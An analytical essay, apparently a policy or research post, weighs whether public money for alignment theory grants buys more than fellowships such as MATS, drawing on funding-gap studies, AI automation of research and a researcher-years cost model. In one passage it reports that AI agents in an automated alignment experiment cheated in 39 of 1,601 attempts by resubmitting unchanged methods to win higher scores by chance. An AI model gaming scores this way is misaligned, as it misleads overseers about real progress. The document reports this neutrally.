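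MATS may also influence where people want to work. A reader of MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 programme suggested that the programme's culture, mentors and selection process might favour people who want to join the companies building the largest models. That is good if those people end up working in safety, but less so if they can only find other jobs.

Whether this risk outweighs the benefit depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good an alignment researcher does. Suppose a programme trains 100 people, adding 23 to alignment and 5 to capabilities. It does more harm than good only if the harm from each person added to capabilities is more than 4.6 times (23 ÷ 5) the good from each person added to alignment.

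That seems unlikely for a typical researcher. Companies can fill capabilities jobs from a large pool of applicants, so one more makes little difference there compared with alignment, which is a much smaller field. Some of the five would probably have worked on capabilities anyway. But the average could be misleading if one exceptional person finds a way to speed up the whole industry. Theory programmes have some reason to worry about this, because they look for people who might have unusual ideas. At least one researcher, Joel Veness, has moved from AIXI to capabilities research.

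### When funding stops

Trained people are a less durable return than papers in one respect. Other researchers can still read a paper after its author's grant ends, but the field may lose most of the benefit of training a student who leaves.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of funding delays on the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and researchers can apply to renew it. Even when a renewal succeeds, there may be a gap before the new money comes, sometimes because Congress has not passed a budget. About one in five of the R01s successfully renewed between 2005 and 2018 had a gap of more than 30 days.

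Tham and colleagues used university payroll records to find out who worked in each laboratory and tax records to follow their jobs. They compared laboratories that had a funding gap with laboratories whose money came on time. In the laboratories funded on time, the share of people with no job in the United States rose from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later. A rise like this is normal, since students finish their degrees and some people move abroad. In laboratories that depended on a single R01, a funding gap raised the share by a further 3 percentage points.

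The damage fell mainly on trainees. The increase was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and close to zero for faculty. About 70% of the trainees behind this increase appear to have left the country, and nearly all of them published less than before. Among staff of all kinds who kept working in the United States, earnings fell by 20% compared with people whose laboratories had no gap, so most had not simply moved to better jobs in industry.

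The link between late funding and staff losses doesn't seem to arise because weaker laboratories are more prone to both. Laboratories with and without gaps were similar before their grants expired, and those with gaps had published more. The results also held when the team adjusted for how many times each laboratory had resubmitted its application. Most convincingly, a gap had no effect on jobs in laboratories with more than one R01, which could presumably move salaries to another grant.

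An earlier study, *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023), found that laboratories with a funding gap cut their spending by half over about 15 months, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Most of the cuts were to staff pay. One laboratory head described a technician who had to look for another job during a gap and had already started it when the money arrived. Longer gaps did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that even a month or two is enough to lose people.

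Although biomedical laboratories differ from alignment groups, a theory group that depends on one grant is in a similar position, and in some ways a worse one. Alignment Project grants last at most two years, compared with four or five for an R01, so the group risks a funding gap more often. Every laboratory in the study eventually had its grant renewed, whereas UK AISI has said it is unlikely to repeat its programme in 2026. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had spent years applying for safety jobs and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

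People leaving alignment may also have better alternatives than biologists do. A theorist who can program might double their salary at an AI company, possibly in capabilities research. The drop in earnings that Tham and colleagues found may therefore not occur in AI, but a funding gap could still do harm by moving people into the work that worried the funder.

The study's clearest practical lesson is that a second funder protects trainees. A government that wants to keep the people it trains could decide on renewals well before a grant ends, or coordinate with a charity so that their grants to the same group expire in different years. Either would probably cost much less than training replacements.

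## How long human researchers will be needed, with a worked estimate

Steady funding can keep trained people in alignment, but their training benefits the field only while it still needs human researchers. A student who starts a four-year doctorate in January 2027 will finish at the start of 2031. If AI systems do all the alignment research by then, the public will have paid for skills that nobody uses. Paying for findings carries a similar risk, because an AI system might prove the same theorem a year later at very little cost.

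### How much research AI systems already do

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

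In February, the odds that Claude was leading a given piece of work were at most 1 to 99. By August they were 26 to 74, about 35 times as high. If the odds rise by the same factor again by February 2027, Claude will be leading more than 90% of the work. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, though, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace their reasoning.

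In the short run, this kind of help makes trained people more valuable. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Coding is only part of research, so output can't have risen eightfold, but Kwa (2026) concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

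Whether people stay valuable depends more on judgement, including the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as training a language model or making one resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI agent wrote the code every time. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard. A model that matched that attempt's score in 20 hours, when the expert needed 40, would get a multiplier of 2.

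Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Every problem came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts were not tested on the harder version. The test also did not include choosing which problem to work on.

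None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea, meaning a component that did not already exist in the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this result doesn't show that only people can be original. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned existing recipes, 72% combined published ones and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent something.

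Models are also getting better at choosing the next step in a longer project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Proofs that few people have read

AI systems have gone further in mathematics than in experimental research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture states that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of a large system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026)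 wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

In late October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's VP≠VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Theorists had regarded VP≠VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

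These results are in complexity theory, which is one of the Alignment Project's priorities, though they are not about alignment. An AI system might settle the project's open question about prover-estimator debate, as one settled the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a grant holder who spends two years on that question now risks an AI answering it first.

Something similar has already happened to people who trained on such problems. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, August 2026) describes mixed feelings after OpenAI's models reached a problem that had taken up a couple of years of graduate school. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that some graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on quantum computing, which an AI system proved that autumn. On Pavitt's view, they lost less than it seems because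 the years of work trained them whether or not they found the answer first, though this is a consolation only if somebody still wants what they learned.

For now, experts are in demand as readers. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's write-up of the Unique Games proof "impossible to read" without AI help. She spent weeks studying it with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and used OpenAI's model as an assistant. In a three-hour lecture in November, she still did not get to the soundness analysis, an essential part of the argument.

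However, mathematicians can often trust a proof without reading it. Many new proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and reading it at one line a second without a break would take about 200 days. Almost nobody needs to read it, because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians agree about what it means.

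Alignment has few statements like that. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem about "aligned" agents, but not that the theorem's definition of "aligned" matches what people want. Aaronson, who began teaching a university course on alignment theory in 2026, says the field has no "accepted body of mathematical theory". There is therefore still work for people who can write good definitions. AI systems might learn to write them too, but the autumn's results are weak evidence on whether they will, because most of them answered questions that people had posed years before.

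### AI systems doing alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the closest test in alignment itself, an experiment in which AI agents worked on ten known problems, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes, receive a score and share the result for the others to build on.

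The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model resists 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100% and scores 0.5. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores by multiplying them and taking a root. A method that scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore got 0 overall, so an agent could not score well by improving on one benchmark alone.

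For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. A second comparison was less favorable to human researchers, since thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But every run began with a survey of earlier papers, most of them written by people.

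In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The weaker model had done a good part of the alignment work, though only on the ten problems the audit covered.

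People had chosen those problems and their benchmarks. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, so somebody had to design the checks that caught them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for agent foundations or interpretability theory, perhaps because neither has a score for agents to improve.

### Cheaper results and the value of judgement

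This evidence could mean that trained theorists will soon be worth little, because nobody will pay $150 an hour for work that costs $4. It could instead mean that cheap results make people who can pose problems and judge answers more valuable.

Suppose a research project takes ten hours of producing results and two hours of judging them. If people do both at $150 an hour, a project costs $1,800, and a budget of $18,000 pays for ten projects, including 20 hours of judging. If machines produce the results at $4 an hour, a project costs $340, and the same budget pays for about 53 projects, including 106 hours of judging. Demand for judges rises about fivefold, but total demand for human work falls from 120 hours to 106, and someone who can only produce results has no job. The gain to judges lasts only until machines can do the judging too.

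Moshkovitz leans towards the second reading. She told Aaronson that one possible future for mathematics would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. There is some evidence that knowledge helps people use AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. But these were ordinary coding sessions, and newer models may need less direction.

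In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at UK AISI (2026) give the best argument that alignment will need human judgement for longer than other fields. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria for success. People's judgement on some fuzzy tasks is systematically wrong, and nobody can train an AI system reliably on approval from people who are often mistaken. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment they might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system.

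One of these tasks is adding up evidence. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is honest, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of dishonesty falls to about 1 in 2^10, or 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of dishonesty is then about 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Papers by copies of one AI system may share many such assumptions, and a reviewer may not notice them.

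Bowkis and colleagues expect people eventually to do something like a funding body's job, steering the research and evaluating what comes out. This supports training more people, but only if the training improves their judgement. Their argument also gives a reason to pay for results, because one remedy they propose is a better theory of how a model's behaviour generalises from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. The Alignment Project's learning theory agenda includes this question.

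AI is already good at the more mechanical part of judging research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems in 2024 could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time on one benchmark, and fifteen months later they had largely solved that benchmark. It is harder to score how well AI decides whether a paper matters.

### What a theory grant buys in people

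The arguments are easier to weigh with numbers. The value of the people a grant trains is roughly

V = N × r × a × t × Y

where N is the number of people trained, r the share who stay in alignment, and a the share of those who would not have come anyway. The skill that carries over to later work is t, and Y is the number of years of useful work each person does. The answer is in researcher-years.

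UK AISI and its partners awarded about £450,000 per project. Suppose a grant of that size trains two people, 60% stay in the field, 40% of those would not have entered it otherwise, 70% of their skill carries over, and each works for five years. Then V = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 5 = 1.68 researcher-years. If human researchers matter for only two years after the grant ends, V falls to 0.67.

Some of these guesses can give way to figures, though most of the figures come from MATS and not from theory grants.

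| Input | Illustrative value | What the evidence suggests | Effect on V of 1.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained (N) | 2 | 0.8, if a two-year grant pays for two-fifths of each five-year doctorate | 0.67 |
| Stay, and would not have come anyway (r × a) | 0.24 | 0.23–0.36 for MATS, or 0–0.66 allowing for alumni who did not reply | 1.6–2.5, or 0–4.6 |
| Skill carried over (t) | 0.7 | No measurement | 2.4 if all of it carries over |
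| Useful years (Y) | 5 | 0–1.5, from the forecasts below | 0–0.5 |

The forecasts for Y come from Jaffe and Sherburn, who put their measured trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI development. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the extrapolation naive because it assumes that progress on their small, tidy problems carries over to the much larger experiments at AI companies. A student who began a two-year project in January 2027 would finish with a year and a half of useful work left if superintelligence arrived in mid-2030, and none if it arrived in late 2028. A student who began a four-year doctorate that month would finish after both dates.

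A median date for when human researchers will stop being needed can mislead, because there is an even chance that they will be needed for longer. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that they will be needed for two more years or for twelve. After a two-year project, a student would have either no useful years left or ten, an average of five. The illustrative value is therefore reasonable for someone who takes slow progress seriously, and nearly all the value of the training comes from the slow case.

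Human researchers might also stop being needed before superintelligence arrives, if machines take over alignment research first, or they might still be needed afterwards as judges. The forecast gives a rough date for superintelligence, and the dispute about judgement is partly about whether Y ends then.

### What the results would have to be worth

The expected value of the grant's findings, in researcher-years, is V = p × S, where p is the chance that someone uses the result and S is the number of researcher-years it saves. At p = 1%, a result has to save 168 researcher-years to match the value of the researchers the grant trains. At the $80,000 a year that Arb allowed for supporting a researcher, that much work costs about $13 million.

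If fast progress in AI means that human researchers are needed for only two years, the break-even figure falls to 67 researcher-years. This favours results only if S stays the same. Suppose a field has 500 researchers and a new method saves each of them 5% of their time, or 25 researcher-years annually. The method saves 125 researcher-years over five years, but only 50 over two. With a 1% chance of use, the value of the finding falls from 1.25 researcher-years to 0.5, and the value of the people falls from 1.68 to 0.67, a drop of about 60% in both cases.

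M is the number of researchers in the field and f is the fraction of their time saved. The people are worth N × r × a × t × Y and the result is worth p × M × f × Y. Y cancels, so the result is worth more whenever p × M × f is greater than N × r × a × t. With the illustrative inputs, N × r × a × t is 0.336, so p has to be above about 1.3%. Paul Christiano's 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals is well above that, but few grants could claim such a chance.

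The symmetry fails if AI systems use the result after people have stopped doing research. A theorem that helps machines train safer successors could keep saving work indefinitely. But a machine that could use the theorem could perhaps also prove it. In that case, the grant's only benefits would be saving the cost of the machine's proof and making the theorem available earlier. Publicly funded theory is most likely to have lasting value where the hard part is finding the right question, because a good question may be worth having early even if a machine answers it.

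### The same sum for a fellowship

At $1.33 to the pound, £450,000 is about $600,000. MATS spends at least $27,000 on each place in its 12-week programme, so the money would pay for 22 fellows. A fellow who stays for a full year's extension costs about $123,000 in stipends and computing, so the money would pay for 4.9 such fellows. The values of r and a stay the same, and t is 1 because fellows train on the kind of work they go on to do. The last two columns count useful years from the end of each programme, assuming it starts in January 2027.

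| What £450,000 buys | People trained | V, five useful years each | V, people matter until mid-2030 | V, people matter until late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year theory grant | 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12-week fellowship | 22 | 26.4 | 17.2 | 8.7 |
| Fellowship with a year's extension | 4.9 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The figure of 26.4 is too high because it leaves out housing, travel and staff. If these doubled the cost, V would be 13.2. Most fellows also take an extension, so the last row is closer to the usual case. Cheaper programmes may do better, but the estimates vary widely. At $30,000 per new researcher, the upper end of Arb's headline range for AI Safety Camp, the same money would add 20 researchers and 100 researcher-years. At $187,000 each, the least favourable figure from Arb's survey, it would add about three researchers and 16 researcher-years. In both cases, the recruits would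 still need more training.

Fellowships also rely on doctorates that others have paid for. If doctorates were as common among fellows as among ARENA participants (12 of 26), adding that share of a $250,000 doctorate would raise the cost of the year-long fellowship to about $238,000 per fellow and cut V to 3.0. The fellowship would still be ahead of the theory grant.

### Which inputs change the ranking

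Retention and the counterfactual strongly affect V, but they can't change which scheme ranks higher if their values are the same for both. There is little evidence that the values differ between schemes, but a theorist might be less likely to enter alignment without a grant, which would raise a, or less likely to find a job in it, which would lower r.

The fellowship trains more people than the theory grant and finishes sooner, so it comes out ahead on training however long human researchers are needed, and its relative lead grows as that period gets shorter. If each trainee has five useful years, the year-long fellowship produces 3.5 times as many useful researcher-years as the grant. If human researchers are needed only until mid-2030, it produces about five times as many.

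The chance of a useful result can change the ranking. With five useful years, the grant is 4.2 researcher-years behind the year-long fellowship, not counting the fellows' own research. A method that saved the field 25 researcher-years annually would close that gap if it had a 3.4% chance of being used. If human researchers are needed only until mid-2030, the required chance rises to about 5.6%. If they are needed only until late 2028, no chance is high enough, because the result arrives too late for any human researcher to use.

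The other input that could reverse the order is t. Counting only the researchers trained, the theory grant would match the year-long fellowship if a year of a theorist's later work were worth about 2.4 years of a fellow's. That is implausible if both spend their time running experiments, which machines increasingly choose and carry out. It is more plausible if the scarce skill is noticing that ten reassuring papers share one bad assumption, and years of theory teach people to do that.

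Researchers could measure this with an exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If people from theory groups and people from fellowships took the same test, the difference in what they caught would give a first estimate of t long before a student who enrols in January 2027 finishes.
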